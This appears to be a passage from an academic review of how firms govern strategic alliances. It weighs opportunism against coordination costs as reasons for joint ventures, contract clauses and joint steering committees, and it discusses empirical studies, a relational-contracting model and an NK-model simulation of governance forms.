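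Firms counted as product-market competitors if their main business had the same detailed industry code, and as geographic competitors if they had headquarters in the same country. Both kinds of competition made partners more likely to limit their alliance to research and development, and competitors were especially reluctant to add joint marketing. Partners' choices reflected more than fear of competitors. The overlap between their technologies strongly predicted whether they manufactured together, which Oxley and Sampson attribute to how well firms can absorb each other's knowledge.

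These results show that the two-by-two test can mislead when partners' fear of each other affects how they divide the work. Suppose two rivals would work best by designing and building a device together, but they fear each other, so they split the project into separate pieces and sign a contract. A researcher who studies the deal afterward will record high hazard, low interdependence and no joint venture. The table would count this case against the opportunism theory and in favour of the coordination theory, even though fear of the partner determined the whole arrangement, including the low interdependence.

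The form of an alliance also seems to affect its tasks. Oxley and Sampson found that partners with a broad range of joint activities were more likely to choose a joint venture, and that choosing a joint venture encouraged partners to do more together. They had expected the second effect because a protected firm can safely expose more of its work. A joint venture might also make a broad range of work easier to run, so the effect is compatible with both theories. In either case, a simple correlation between interdependence and joint ventures will overstate how much interdependence leads partners to choose hierarchy.

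### Similar and dissimilar partners

Another approach is to look for a measure that rises with one danger and falls with the other. Colombo (2003), in *Alliance form*, gave special attention to how similar the partners' technological specialities were, in order to distinguish a contractual explanation of alliance forms from one based on the firms' competences. His sample was 271 agreements made between 1983 and 1986 among 67 North American, European and Japanese firms. Some were equity joint ventures, and the rest were non-equity agreements, either bilateral or unilateral.

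Similarity between partners is an attractive measure because it makes coordination easier but opportunism more of a risk. Two firms that make the same kind of chip understand each other's drawings, but each can also use the other's secrets immediately. A chip maker and a software company have more trouble understanding each other and less use for each other's secrets. On this reasoning, more joint ventures among similar firms would suggest that firms form them out of fear of opportunism, while more among dissimilar firms would suggest that they form them to help with coordination.

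This measure is not decisive either. Sampson expects the hazard of opportunism to rise with the difference between the partners, because very different firms each have more that the other lacks. She expects the rise to level off at some point, because a firm has to know something about a field before it can steal from it. If she is right, frequent joint ventures among dissimilar firms could also reflect fear of opportunism. In her own sample, the difference between the partners' patent portfolios had no significant effect on the alliance's form. However, that difference varied little, because at least half of the alliances had the highest possible score, meaning the partners' patents had no classes in common.

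### The cost of the wrong form

Sampson examined both the partners' choice of form and how much innovation firms lost when the form did not suit the alliance. If hierarchy solves a problem, partners that have the problem should do better under hierarchy.

She first estimated each alliance's chance of being a joint venture from the features described above, and used it as her measure of opportunism hazard. She classed the hazard as high if the chance was above 60 percent and low if it was below 40 percent. She then counted the patents that each firm applied for in the four years after the alliance began, giving more weight to those that later patents cited more often. She corrected the estimates for selection, because firms do not choose a form at random. Finally, she calculated how many patents a typical firm with the "wrong" form would have had with each form.

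For low-hazard alliances, the weighted patent count was 107 under a contract and 26 under a joint venture. For high-hazard alliances, the counts were 109 and 113. A firm with an unnecessary joint venture lost about three quarters of its expected patents, while a firm that lacked a recommended joint venture lost less than 4 percent. A looser dividing line of 50 percent gives similar results, except that joint ventures have a 12 percent advantage in the high-hazard group. According to Sampson's tables and conclusion, the right form gave 61 to 62 percent more patents on average than the wrong one, although her introduction gives 138 percent.

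Sampson presents the result as support for transaction cost economics, but her hazard measure assumes that every feature that leads partners to choose a joint venture does so by making cheating easier. She acknowledges that her method depends on this assumption. If one assumed instead that these features make coordination harder, the same numbers could be labeled "coordination needs", so the study does not separate the two explanations. Both explanations imply that a joint venture helps where it seems most needed, and an advantage of 4 to 12 percent is weak support for that claim.

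The estimates for particular kinds of joint venture fit the coordination argument less well. With other measured features held equal, firms in joint ventures of more than two partners had about 79 percent fewer weighted patents than firms in joint ventures of two. Firms in international joint ventures had about 60 percent fewer than firms in domestic ones. In contractual alliances, neither feature made a significant difference. More partners and national borders should both increase the need for coordination, so a common board and manager ought to be especially valuable in these alliances. Sampson suggests that when there are many partners, they may do better making decisions more independently. This fits Galbraith's warning about overloaded managers and casts doubt on Sampson's assumption that the costs of bureaucracy do not depend on the features of the alliance.

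None of this is conclusive. Sampson counted the patents of whole corporations, and one alliance contributes only a small part of a large firm's patents. Joint ventures may also pursue longer projects whose patents appear after four years. Her model also sorts alliances rather weakly. It predicts the form correctly in 86 percent of cases, but guessing "contract" every time would do as well, since 399 of the 464 alliances were contracts. Because joint ventures were rare, few alliances can have had a predicted chance of being one above 60 percent, so the comparison for high-hazard alliances is the less reliable one. Sampson also expects the bureaucracy of a common manager to do less harm in manufacturing or supply than in research.

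### Could honest partners simply promise?

Transaction cost economists can object that the two-by-two table presents their theory too narrowly, because they have long studied how partners adapt to surprises as well as how they cheat. Sampson's comparison of alliance forms includes adaptation. Partners with a contract adapt quickly but separately. In the alliance between Ramtron and Fujitsu, for example, each firm managed the part of the programme at its own site. Partners in a joint venture adapt more slowly but together, because they have to reach a consensus. If the theory already covers joint adaptation, it can also explain why interdependent partners choose joint ventures, and coordination costs may seem to be a new name for something already in the theory.

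But the theory still needs opportunism to explain why surprises lead to hierarchy. Oliver Williamson's general argument about contracts is that no contract can cover every surprise, but honest partners can add a general promise to share what they know when something unforeseen happens, do what is best for both of them together, and divide the gains by an agreed formula. Because they will keep this promise, they do not need a manager with authority over both firms. Partners choose hierarchy only when one of them might break the promise. On this view, an honest manufacturer and an honest shipping company should sign a contract however closely their work is connected. The two theories therefore still make different predictions about logistics alliances.

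The promise does not help when honest people disagree about what is best. In the earlier example, the firm testing the drug and the firm developing the tablet both want the drug approved as soon as possible and have agreed how to divide the profit. The trial shows that patients need a higher dose. The trial team wants to continue with two of the old tablets, because every month of delay is costly. The tablet team wants to wait for a new tablet, because it believes that two old tablets will dissolve differently from one new one and spoil the results. Each team is relying on what it knows best, and neither is lying or seeking an advantage. Both believe they are already doing what is best for both firms, so the promise to do so cannot settle their disagreement.

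Gulati and colleagues note that people from different organizations may disagree about which tasks depend on each other most, how closely they need to fit, and when the fit is good enough. Partners can often reconcile their views with enough communication, but the time this takes is one of the coordination costs that the promise was supposed to make harmless.

Transaction cost economists can repair the promise by having the firms promise to do what a named project head decides, rather than what is best. Honest partners will keep this promise too, even when they think the project head is wrong. The repair works, but it brings back hierarchy, because the project head now has authority over people in both firms. It also shows that authority can be useful without opportunism, which is a large part of what Gulati and Singh claimed. It does not justify shared ownership, since the firms created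 the authority by contract. Furlotti (2007), in *Planning for Risk or Planning for Performance?*, likewise argues that technology contracts respond to coordination concerns as well as to hazards.

Hierarchical controls are also supposed to make up for people's limited attention, but a contract can help too. The chip makers SGS-Thomson and Benchmarq each agreed by contract to commit at least five employees to a joint product definition team and to appoint a coordinator through whom all communication would pass.

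The limits of the project head's authority are a better reason for honest partners to want a joint company. Suppose the project head tells the tablet firm to clear its only coating machine for two weeks. The firm may honestly believe that the promise covered decisions about the drug but not about machines it also needs for other customers. The partners then disagree about who may decide, and the project head cannot settle the question without assuming the very authority in dispute. Such disputes should be rarer in a joint venture, because it can own the machine and employ the people who run it. Sampson points out that among the alliances she compares, only joint ventures can legally own what the partners contribute. This reason for equity applies only when partners cannot list the shared resources beforehand, and neither Sampson nor Oxley and Sampson measured how often that happens.

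Good-faith disagreements can also create the distrust that the example excluded. Gulati and colleagues warn that if the partners' expectations differ for long, the result can be conflict, weaker commitment and the end of the alliance. The tablet firm that refuses to clear its machine may look selfish to a partner that doesn't know its other obligations. The partner may then hold back its own best people, and the alliance then has a cooperation problem as well. A researcher who studies the alliance after it ends will find two firms accusing each other of bad faith, and will probably classify the case as opportunism.

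## Coordinating through contracts and joint committees instead of equity

Contracts gave both Stinchcombe's oil operators and the project head in the drug example authority over people in other firms, without shared ownership. A critic of Gulati and Singh can therefore accept that interdependent tasks create a need for authority but deny that meeting it requires equity.

Given this objection, partners should also compare the joint venture with a contract that includes a joint committee. In the earlier numerical example, each problem took ten staff-days to sort out under a contract with no joint authority and four under a joint venture, which took 1,000 more staff-days to set up and run. Suppose that adding a joint committee to the contract reduces the time per problem to 5.5 staff-days but takes 200 more staff-days to set up and run. On the fully reciprocal project, with its 324 problems,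 the committee saves 324 × 4.5 − 200 = 1,258 staff-days compared with the bare contract, while the joint venture saves 324 × 6 − 1,000 = 944. The committee is therefore the best of the three. The joint venture becomes the better choice only above 533 problems, where saving a further 1.5 staff-days per problem offsets the 800 extra staff-days it takes to set up and run.

With these numbers, partners that become more interdependent first change from a simple contract to an elaborate one. They go on to equity only in extreme cases, or never, if a committee settles problems as fast as a manager does. Researchers who classify alliances by legal form miss the first change, because both kinds of contract count as contractual alliances. Several scholars therefore began to study the contracts themselves.

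### Clauses that coordinate

Reuer, Ariño and Mellewigt (2006), in *Entrepreneurial Alliances as Contractual Forms*, found that alliance contracts in the German telecommunications industry differed greatly in complexity, meaning the number and strictness of their provisions. Reuer and Ariño (2007), in *Strategic alliance contracts*, examined whether complexity is a single property and found two dimensions, enforcement and coordination. Schweitzer and Gudergan, in *Contracting and Governance in Alliances*, give examples of each. An enforcement provision may let a firm end the alliance, or bring in a third party to judge, after a severe breach of its intellectual property rights. Coordination provisions are less strict and mostly concern information, such as how the partners will use shared resources.

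The two dimensions suggest that firms adjust enforcement and coordination at least partly separately. If every clause were a safeguard against cheating, we would expect firms that fear being cheated to want more clauses of every kind. Some clauses serve both purposes, however. For example, a firm can use its partner's monthly progress reports to plan for when a component will arrive and to check whether the partner has done any work.

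According to Schweitzer and Gudergan, Reuer and Ariño also found that contract complexity varied with the partners' alliance-specific investments and the alliance's planned duration. Earlier alliances between the same partners did not remove the need for enforcement provisions. Partners who know each other well still negotiate protection, so they are not necessarily the honest partners described in the coordination argument.

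Trust affects the two functions differently. In *Trust and Formal Contracts in Interorganizational Relationships*, Mellewigt, Madhok and Weibel (2007) found that high trust weakened the link between control concerns (worries about the partner's conduct) and complex contracts, but strengthened the link between coordination concerns and complex contracts. This is hard to explain if contracts only prevent cheating. Perhaps a firm that trusts its partner reads a long list of procedures as useful instructions, while a suspicious firm looks for traps in it. The result may also explain why scholars have disagreed about whether trust replaces contracts. If trust leads one pair of firms to drop five safeguards and another pair to add five procedures, a study that only counts clauses will find no effect of trust.

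Firms also learn from working together what their earlier contracts left out. In *Repeated Interactions and Contractual Detail*, Vanneste and Puranam (2010) compared this learning effect across the technical and legal terms of the same contracts, using a survey of information technology procurement by 788 small and medium-sized Dutch firms. The effect was stronger for technical terms. Technical terms, which describe what the supplier must deliver, roughly correspond to coordination clauses, and legal terms to safeguards. But buying a computer system usually involves less joint work than an alliance does.

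Argyres, Bercovitz and Mayer (2007) studied 386 contracts in a similar field, information technology services. Repeated dealings led two firms to plan more for contingencies in their later contracts. Contingency planning and detailed task descriptions also went together, plausibly because it is hard to plan for departures from a task that nobody has described. The increase in planning suggests that contracts are more than a substitute for trust, since otherwise they should have become less detailed as the firms got to know each other. Experience need not make contracts longer, though, because two firms that know a routine well have little reason to write it down.

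Contracts help partners coordinate. Hoetker and Mellewigt (2004), in *Choice and Performance of Governance Mechanisms*, cite Gulati and Singh for this point. They also mention research by Mayer and Argyres, who found clauses meant to prevent coordination failures by covering the reporting of technical problems, delivery dates and how the partners' systems interact. But such clauses work best when the parties can say in advance what they need. Hoetker and Mellewigt observe that it is more realistic to set a date for delivering a generator than for mastering a partner's knowledge.

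Adding clauses for every eventuality is not a good solution either, because clauses depend on each other just as tasks do. *Contractual complexity and the cognitive load of R&D alliance contracts*, a study of nearly 400 biopharmaceutical contracts, treats the mental effort of understanding a contract as part of its complexity. An engineer who must consult six connected clauses before changing a tablet recipe may not consult any of them. A contract can therefore add to the coordination costs it is supposed to reduce.

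### Joint steering committees

Partners can avoid some of this by agreeing on who will decide instead of what to decide. In biotechnology alliances, they often set up a joint steering committee of managers from each partner, with decision powers set by contract. The committee typically approves the research plan and budget, decides whether a drug candidate should move to the next stage, and supervises subcommittees for work such as manufacturing. It usually has no power to amend the contract or to make a partner spend more than that partner has agreed to.

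In *Beyond contracts*, Reuer and Devarakonda show that partners in non-equity alliances create elaborate committee structures with defined authority and oversight duties, and that these structures have several key features of hierarchy. They dispute the common view that only safeguards and incentives hold such alliances together. Gulati and Singh's ranking of alliances by legal form does not capture this hierarchy.

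In *Mechanisms of hybrid governance* (2016), Reuer and Devarakonda used biopharmaceutical alliances to identify what leads firms to adopt steering committees. They theorize that partners are more likely to use them when they have a substantial need for coordinated adaptation, which means changing course together as circumstances change. The committee guides the partners' interactions, deals with events they did not foresee in the contract, and calms conflicts before they grow. Gulati and Singh assigned a similar task to hierarchical controls, but here the partners perform it without exchanging shares.

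The study covers non-equity alliances, however, so it does not show how many of these partners would otherwise have formed a joint venture. Firms with the most difficult coordination problems may have chosen equity and therefore be missing from the sample. A committee's existence also does not prove that the partners wanted it for coordination. Devarakonda's *Administrative mechanisms in alliance governance* examines joint committees and board seats as controls that also protect firms against misappropriation of their knowledge. For example, a manager on a committee that approves research plans is well placed to notice when the partner asks for information it does not need. Studies of committees therefore have the same identification problem as studies of joint ventures.

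Committees usually decide by consensus, so a disagreement between the partners blocks a decision that a general manager could make alone. Contracts commonly send the dispute to senior executives on both sides for a fixed period. If they also fail to agree, the contract may give one partner the final say on certain matters, send the question to an outside expert or arbitrator, or leave things as they are. Each option has drawbacks. Executives take time and know less about the work, an arbitrator may know less still, and leaving things as they are favours whichever partner wants to do nothing.

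In *Hybrid Administrative Interfaces*, Hanisch, Reuer and colleagues (2024) studied when firms delegate authority to a steering committee and when authority reverts to one partner. They argue that joint coordination concerns make delegation more likely. Because consensus can stall decisions, they treat the rule for deadlocks as a separate choice. Two alliances with identical committees can work very differently if one contract gives a partner the final decision and the other requires agreement on everything.

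The disagreement about the tablet shows why this rule matters. Many partners would divide final authority by expertise, so that the trial firm decides about the trial and the tablet firm decides about production. This works well for a chain of tasks. But here the trial firm might decide to continue with two old tablets per patient, while the tablet firm decides to stop making the old tablet and develop the new one. Each firm would have acted within its authority, yet the trial would run out of tablets. Dividing authority by subject fails when the subjects are reciprocally interdependent, which is also when partners most need a decision.

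The partners can avoid the clash by letting one firm make the final decision on both subjects. Honest partners should accept this fairly easily, provided the firm in charge listens to the other's experts. But a partner that distrusts the other will hesitate to hand over so much power and may prefer a joint company with a manager who answers to both. It would then be choosing the joint company partly because it fears opportunism, even though the immediate problem is slow coordination.

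A joint company can also deadlock. If two parents each own half and appoint half of the board, the board can be as divided as a committee. The joint company has an advantage only for decisions that the parents are willing to leave to its manager, and they can give a project head similar powers by contract. It then matters most whether the project head can control the people and equipment that those decisions concern.

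### Committees and the knowledge they handle

Scholars often contrast formal contracts with relational governance, which relies on trust and personal contact. *Do Formal Contracts and Relational Governance Function as Substitutes or Complements?* (Poppo and Zenger, 2002) uses survey data to argue that firms need both. A contract makes expectations explicit, while trust and norms of sharing information help with what it leaves out.

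Hoetker and Mellewigt asked when each kind of governance works better. They sent questionnaires to all 257 companies licensed in Germany to build telecommunications networks or offer public voice telephony, and 83 replied. A senior manager at each company described its most important alliance and rated, on five-point scales, how much the partners used certain mechanisms and how well these worked. The eight "contractual" mechanisms included business plans, reports and service agreements. The seven "relational" ones included steering committees, project groups, expert committees and a cooperation manager, as well as face-to-face meetings of top managers.

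Hoetker and Mellewigt classify a steering committee with written powers as relational governance, whereas Reuer and Devarakonda regard it as a form of hierarchy. Hoetker and Mellewigt's findings on relational governance are therefore largely evidence about the joint bodies that might replace a joint company.

Alliances that involved more knowledge used more of these relational mechanisms, and alliances with more physical assets used more contractual ones. The published estimates imply that, for an alliance that scores 4 on knowledge assets and 2 on physical assets, using relational mechanisms one point more on the five-point scale raises overall performance by about one point. With the scores reversed, performance falls by 1.1 points. At the sample averages, the effect is almost zero. Hoetker and Mellewigt attribute the harm to the cost of taking well-paid people away from their normal work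 and to the leniency that develops between people who meet often. They found no comparable effect for contractual mechanisms.

These estimates are fragile. The coefficient that links knowledge to relational mechanisms is 0.199 with a standard error of 0.149, which is significant only in a one-sided test at the 10 percent level. Knowledge assets and physical assets had a correlation of 0.77, so few alliances can have had much of one and little of the other. The "physical" assets also included brand names, licences and capital. The same managers rated both the mechanisms and the results, so a manager who was pleased with an alliance may have rated both highly.

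With those reservations, the survey supports using joint bodies in alliances where partners combine knowledge, but not setting up as many as possible. Partners who used more relational mechanisms rated those mechanisms as less successful, which suggests that committees can take up the time they are meant to save. The survey did not compare joint bodies with joint ventures, so it does not show that they help with knowledge as much as shared ownership would.

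### Three or more partners

A committee has a harder time coordinating an alliance of more than two firms. If three firms take two tasks each in the fully reciprocal six-task project, twelve of the fifteen links cross a boundary between firms, compared with nine when two firms take three tasks each. The number of relationships between firms also grows, from one with two firms to three with three firms and ten with five. Partners can replace the separate agreements with one contract and one committee, but a dispute between any two of them can then delay all the others.

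Consensus also becomes less likely as more firms join the committee. Suppose that each firm independently accepts a reasonable proposal nine times out of ten. Two firms will both accept it 81 percent of the time, three firms 73 percent, and five firms only 59 percent. Real firms' opinions will not be independent, and the committee can revise a proposal before voting, but each additional firm still has a veto when decisions must be unanimous.

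Unlike two equal partners, however, three firms can decide by majority vote. If each firm has the same nine-in-ten chance of accepting a proposal, at least two of the three will accept it 97 percent of the time. The drawback is that a firm may have to carry out a decision it opposed. An honest firm will do so if it agreed to majority voting and the decision lies within the committee's powers. A less honest firm may assign its weakest staff to the task, and the committee will have trouble proving it.

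The German survey also provides evidence that size is a burden. Each additional partner was associated with a performance rating 0.185 points lower on the five-point scale, where the sample average was 3.25. Hoetker and Mellewigt attribute this to the difficulty of managing alliances with many partners. Their result does not show whether equity makes such alliances easier to manage. *Governance in Multilateral R&D Alliances*, in the journal Organization Science, examines multi-partner research alliances, but most of the studies discussed so far were designed around two partners.

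Sampson found that additional partners were associated with fewer patents in joint ventures but made no significant difference in contractual alliances. This gives little support to using equity in large alliances. If joint ventures do worse with more partners because every partner is involved in every decision, large alliances should first try to reduce the number of links between firms, and only then consider who should have authority over those that remain.

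### Decisions that a contract cannot transfer

Defenders of equity can reply that a contract may grant authority without giving actual control. The tablet firm's own staff run the coating machine in its own factory. Even if the contract lets the project head claim the machine for a week, the firm can schedule maintenance for that week or assign its least experienced operator. A court would have to decide whether the maintenance was necessary, probably long after the drug trial had ended.

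*Strategic alliances: Bridges between "islands of conscious power"* (Baker, Gibbons and Murphy, 2008) provides a theory of such cases. Its model is based on detailed discussions with practitioners, who worried less about investments that a partner might exploit than about spillovers, the effects of one firm's decisions on another. They also emphasized that contracting problems continue after events have made clear what the firms should do.

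Baker and colleagues consider firms that cannot write a complete contract in advance and cannot make an enforceable bargain later, once they know the circumstances. Whoever controls a decision will make it in its own interest, so the choice of owner changes the decision itself. The partners should therefore choose the arrangement that gives the highest total payoff, given that each will use its control selfishly. In many older economic models, firms also lack a complete contract, but they can bargain once they know the circumstances and will reach the decision that is best for both together. Ownership in those models still affects how the firms divide the gains, and therefore how much they invest beforehand.

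A simplified example with invented numbers shows why moving a decision right by contract can differ from moving ownership. Each quarter, the drug project could use the coating machine for two weeks, which would be worth 100 to the trial firm and 20 to the tablet firm. The tablet firm would lose 60 in income from other customers in a quiet quarter and 200 in a busy one. The project should therefore get the machine only in quiet quarters, when the total gain of 120 exceeds the loss. Both firms can tell whether a quarter is quiet or busy, but they cannot prove it to a court.

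If the tablet firm keeps control, it compares its own gain of 20 with a loss of at least 60 and never clears the machine, so the partners together lose 60 in every quiet quarter. If the contract instead gives the trial firm an effective right to claim the machine, the trial firm gains 100 and does not bear the lost income. It therefore claims the machine every time, and the partners lose 80 in every busy quarter. A fixed fee doesn't solve this, because the trial firm always claims the machine at any fee below 100 and never does at any higher fee. The fee would have to depend on whether the quarter was busy, which the court cannot verify.

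Now suppose a joint venture owns the machine and receives both the drug's whole profit and the machine's income from other customers. Its manager compares the drug's 120 with outside income of 60 in a quiet quarter and 200 in a busy one, and makes the right decision both times. As the owner, the venture controls the machine and bears the consequences of how it is used, whereas the contract gave the trial firm only control.

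The venture has no such advantage if its use of the machine does enough damage elsewhere. Suppose customers who have to wait for their coatings also stop buying the tablet firm's other products, and the firm loses another 100. Clearing the machine in a quiet quarter now brings 120 − 60 − 100 = −40, so the project should never have it. The venture's manager will clear it anyway, because the additional 100 does not appear in the venture's accounts. It would have been better for the tablet firm to own the machine. Transferring an asset to a joint company can remove one spillover and create another, and the partners have to judge which is larger.

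The firms may also manage without any transfer if they expect to work together long enough. An earlier version of the model, *Relational Contracts in Strategic Alliances* (2002), included informal agreements that firms keep because they value the relationship. In the original example, which had no damage to other products, the trial firm could promise the tablet firm 70 each time the tablet firm clears the machine in a quiet quarter. Each firm would then gain 30. If half of all quarters are quiet, the trial firm would gain an average of 15 per quarter.

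After using the machine, however, the trial firm could keep the 70 and accept that the tablet firm will never help again. If the alliance has a 10 percent chance of ending after each quarter, the trial firm can expect nine more quarters, worth 135, so it should pay. If the chance is 30 percent, it can expect only 2.3 more, worth 35, and will be tempted to break its promise. Shared ownership is therefore most useful when a decision has large spillovers, nobody can enforce an agreement about it, and the partners do not expect a long future together.

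This is a good argument for equity, but it does not show that coordination costs alone require it. The firms in the model pursue their own interests, and the trial firm that keeps the 70 is breaking its word. Honest partners would settle the use of the machine through Williamson's general promise and would not need a joint owner. The model instead explains why authority by contract may not be enough for partners whose interests diverge.

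Honest partners might still benefit from joint ownership if they have to reassign shared equipment very often. A drug project that needs the machine for two weeks a year can schedule them in advance. If its needs change every few days, a committee will spend much of its time collecting information about both firms' orders and ruling on requests. A manager who runs the machine and sees all the orders can simply decide. Whether this justifies a joint company depends on how many such decisions there are and how long each would take the committee. Baker and colleagues' model does not cover this case, since it concerns firms that would misuse their control, and the clause and committee studies did not measure it.

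## Simulated alliances and the redesign of tasks

Researchers cannot collect a sample of real alliances in which every firm is honest, but they can simulate one. They can leave out lies and broken promises, and vary only how the tasks are connected and who makes the decisions. If some forms of alliance still do better than others, fear of a dishonest partner cannot be the reason. Aggarwal, Siggelkow and Singh (2010) built such a simulation in *Governing Collaborative Activity*. Harbir Singh had also written the 1998 article with Gulati.

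### Choices that affect each other

The simulation uses the NK model, which the biologist Stuart Kauffman developed and management scholars later applied to firms. The model treats a firm, or a pair of firms, as a list of *N* yes-or-no choices, such as whether to assign a particular engineer to the alliance. The payoff from each choice depends on that choice and on *K* others. The total payoff is

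*V*(*d*) = Σ *C*ᵢ(*d*), summed over *i* = 1 to *N*,

where *d* is the full list of choices and *C*ᵢ is the payoff from choice *i*. The computer draws the payoffs at random between 0 and 1, with a separate draw for every combination of the *K* + 1 choices that matter to *C*ᵢ. If *K* is zero, a firm can find the best list by improving one choice at a time. If *K* is large, an improvement in one place often does damage in another.

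The smallest interesting case has two choices that affect each other (*N* = 2, *K* = 1). A hardware firm decides whether to use a new sensor, and a software firm decides whether to write a new program for it. The payoffs are invented.

| Sensor | Program | Hardware firm's payoff | Software firm's payoff | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| New | Old | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
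| Old | New | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| New | New | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.6 |

Both firms start with the old version. The hardware firm would fall from 0.5 to 0.4 if it changed alone, and the software firm from 0.5 to 0.3. Neither changes, so they stay at a total of 1.0, although they would reach 1.6 if both changed. Modellers call this a local peak because no single change improves the total.

A common manager doesn't necessarily help. If the manager can try only one change at a time, each attempt lowers the total to 0.6 and the manager gives up. The manager can reach 1.6 only by changing both parts at once.

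Selfish firms sometimes reach a higher total than this manager can. Suppose the hardware firm would get 0.6 instead of 0.4 from using the new sensor with the old program. It now changes the sensor, because it gains 0.1 and ignores the 0.3 that its partner loses. The manager would have refused this change because it lowers the total to 0.8. The software firm then writes the new program to recover its own loss, and the total rises to 1.6.

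### Four ways to govern two firms

Aggarwal and colleagues gave their two simulated firms twelve choices in total. Each firm makes two choices for the alliance and four for its other business, such as how much to spend on branding an existing product. In the simplest pattern of interdependence, which they call fully decomposable, choices interact only within each of these four groups. The second pattern connects all four alliance choices with each other. The third adds links between the alliance and both firms' other business. In the densest pattern, every choice affects every other, so even one firm's branding changes the value of the other firm's branding. The number of local peaks rises from 18 in the simplest pattern to 35, 198 and 315 in the others, out of 4,096 possible combinations.

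The simulations covered four forms of governance. In the modular form, each firm controls its own six choices, considers only its own profit, and decides at the same time as the other. This is close to a contract with no joint authority. In the integrated form, a single decision-maker controls all twelve choices and considers the firms' total profit. This form is more like a merger than an equity joint venture, because a joint venture's manager does not run the parents' other business.

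The remaining forms have a separate alliance manager, who controls the four alliance choices and considers only the alliance's profit. The firms keep control of their other choices, and each counts half of the alliance's profit as its own. In the self-governing alliance, which resembles an autonomous joint venture, the manager decides first and the firms respond. In the ratified alliance, which resembles a committee that needs both partners' consent, the firms decide first. The manager then sends them a ranked list of proposals, and either firm can reject any proposal that would leave it worse off.

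The decision-makers also differ in how well they search. The weakest consider one randomly chosen change to one choice each period. Stronger ones can compare every available change, alter two choices at once, or do both. Each simulation ran for 200 periods, and Aggarwal and colleagues averaged the results over 10,000 random sets of payoffs. A score of 1 means the partners found the best possible combination of choices.

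### When integration helps and when it hurts

For decomposable work, governance hardly mattered in the long run. With the weakest search, all four forms scored about 0.93 after 200 periods. After ten periods, however, the integrated form scored only 0.849, compared with 0.898 for the modular form and about 0.917 for the two with an alliance manager. The integrated form was slower because a single decision-maker has to take unconnected problems in turn, while three can work on them at the same time.

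Full interdependence produced larger differences. The table shows the scores after 200 periods, with the average number of coordination failures in brackets. Aggarwal and colleagues count a coordination failure whenever total profit falls from one period to the next.

| Search in each period | Modular | Self-governing | Ratified | Integrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One random change to one choice | 0.842 (10.3) | 0.833 (6.0) | 0.829 (3.1) | 0.829 (0) |
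| Best of all changes to one choice | 0.761 (47.0) | 0.807 (21.9) | 0.781 (30.5) | 0.845 (0) |
| One random change to one or two choices | 0.818 (35.7) | 0.865 (21.6) | 0.873 (9.6) | 0.895 (0) |
| Best of all changes to one or two choices | 0.747 (71.6) | 0.831 (32.4) | 0.795 (42.9) | 0.912 (0) |

With the weakest search, the integrated form led after ten periods with 0.788 and the modular form came last with 0.747. After 200 periods the ranking had reversed, with the modular form ahead. The sensor example shows why. A decision-maker who considers the whole never accepts a change that lowers the total, and so gets stuck on any of the 315 local peaks it reaches. The modular firms ignore the harm they do to each other, which keeps them moving, so they got stuck at only about 84 combinations.

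Governance therefore affects both coordination and exploration, the search for better combinations. More integration hurts in the short run when the work is decomposable, and in the long run when the work is tightly connected but the person in charge can make only one small change at a time. This long-run loss is small, at 0.829 against 0.842, and the integrated form did best with any stronger search.

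Better search made the modular firms worse off, lowering their score from 0.842 with the weakest search to 0.747 with the strongest. Each firm found more ways to raise its own profit, and more of these damaged the other firm. A company that improves its analysis before joining a loosely governed alliance may make the alliance less successful, at least if everything in it is connected.

The two forms with an alliance manager are more relevant than the integrated form to the choice between a contract and a joint venture. The self-governing alliance scored 0.046 to 0.084 above the modular form, except with the weakest search, where it scored 0.009 below. The ratified alliance scored slightly higher than the self-governing one when decision-makers tried one random change to one or two choices, and lower in the other three cases. So a right of approval did not reliably improve coordination. When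 the firms move first and can compare many alternatives, each often finds one that benefits itself and harms its partner. If the alliance manager moves first, the alliance is already doing well by the time the firms decide, and since they share its profit, they have more to lose by disrupting it.

Aggarwal and colleagues report the two middle patterns only through a regression that pools all the simulations. It indicates that coordination failures do more damage as the work becomes more connected. If failures occur in an additional tenth of periods, the score after 200 periods falls by about 0.016 when only the alliance choices are connected, and by about 0.043 when everything is connected. But the regression does not show which form is best in the middle patterns, which are probably closer to real alliances than a pattern in which all the firms' branding decisions interact.

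### What the simulation leaves out

No firm in the simulation deceives or shirks, but modular firms pursue their own profit at each other's expense, so part of the damage comes from diverging interests and is a cooperation problem. None of the four forms has two separate decision-makers who both aim at the highest total. That case matters most for Gulati and Singh's argument, and without it the results do not measure how much hierarchy would help honest firms with a common goal. The count of coordination failures is also flawed because it includes the hardware firm's selfish step from 1.0 to 0.8, although that step led to the best result.

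The simulated decision-makers also have unrealistically good information. Each knows exactly what payoff a change would bring if the others kept their current choices, so two experts can't honestly disagree about it, as the trial team and the tablet team did. The model also favors the integrated form by leaving out the managerial overload that Galbraith described. With the strongest search, the integrated form's single decision-maker compares 78 possible changes in each period (12 to one choice and 66 to a pair), while each modular firm compares 21. When everyone could consider only one small change, the integrated form lost its long-run advantage.

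The model leaves out the cost of setting up a joint company or running a committee, so a higher score does not show that a governance form is worth its cost. The payoffs are random numbers that stay the same throughout each simulation, and Aggarwal and colleagues did not fit them to any industry. The simulation is therefore better evidence of how governance could matter than of how much it matters in real alliances.

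In one further check, they had one firm count 75 percent of the alliance's profit in its decisions and the other 25 percent. With full interdependence, the more committed firm did worse and the less committed one did better, because it had less reason to avoid harming the alliance. In another check, they changed how many of the twelve choices the alliance manager controlled. With two instead of four, the alliance behaved much like the modular form, and with six it began to resemble the integrated one. The amount of work that partners put under joint control can therefore matter as much as the kind of authority they create.

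### Organizing one project at a time

Partners can organize different projects in different ways. Gerwin and Ferris (2004), in *Organizing New Product Development Projects in Strategic Alliances*, consider two firms that already have a contractual alliance and run several projects under it. For each project, the partners choose whether one or both will do the work, whether they will interact a little or a lot, and whether a project manager will make decisions or the partners will decide by consensus. Gerwin and Ferris identify at least four viable combinations. The best one depends on how new the alliance is, whether the firms have cooperated before, and how the skills for the project are distributed between them.

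Partners also have to weigh the current project against later ones, so they may have good reason to accept more coordination than the current project needs. If one firm has most of the skills and the product has to reach the market quickly, that firm can avoid a lot of coordination by working alone. But the other firm will then learn little of the know-how that people pick up only by taking part, and the two staffs will still be strangers when a later project requires them to work closely. Gerwin and Ferris vary three considerations (time pressure, know-how and future projects) to find the points at which partners should switch from one option to another.

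Gerwin and Ferris also explain how to adjust the theory to joint ventures. A joint venture can still give a project to one parent's engineers or divide it into separate pieces, because shared ownership does not determine who works with whom.

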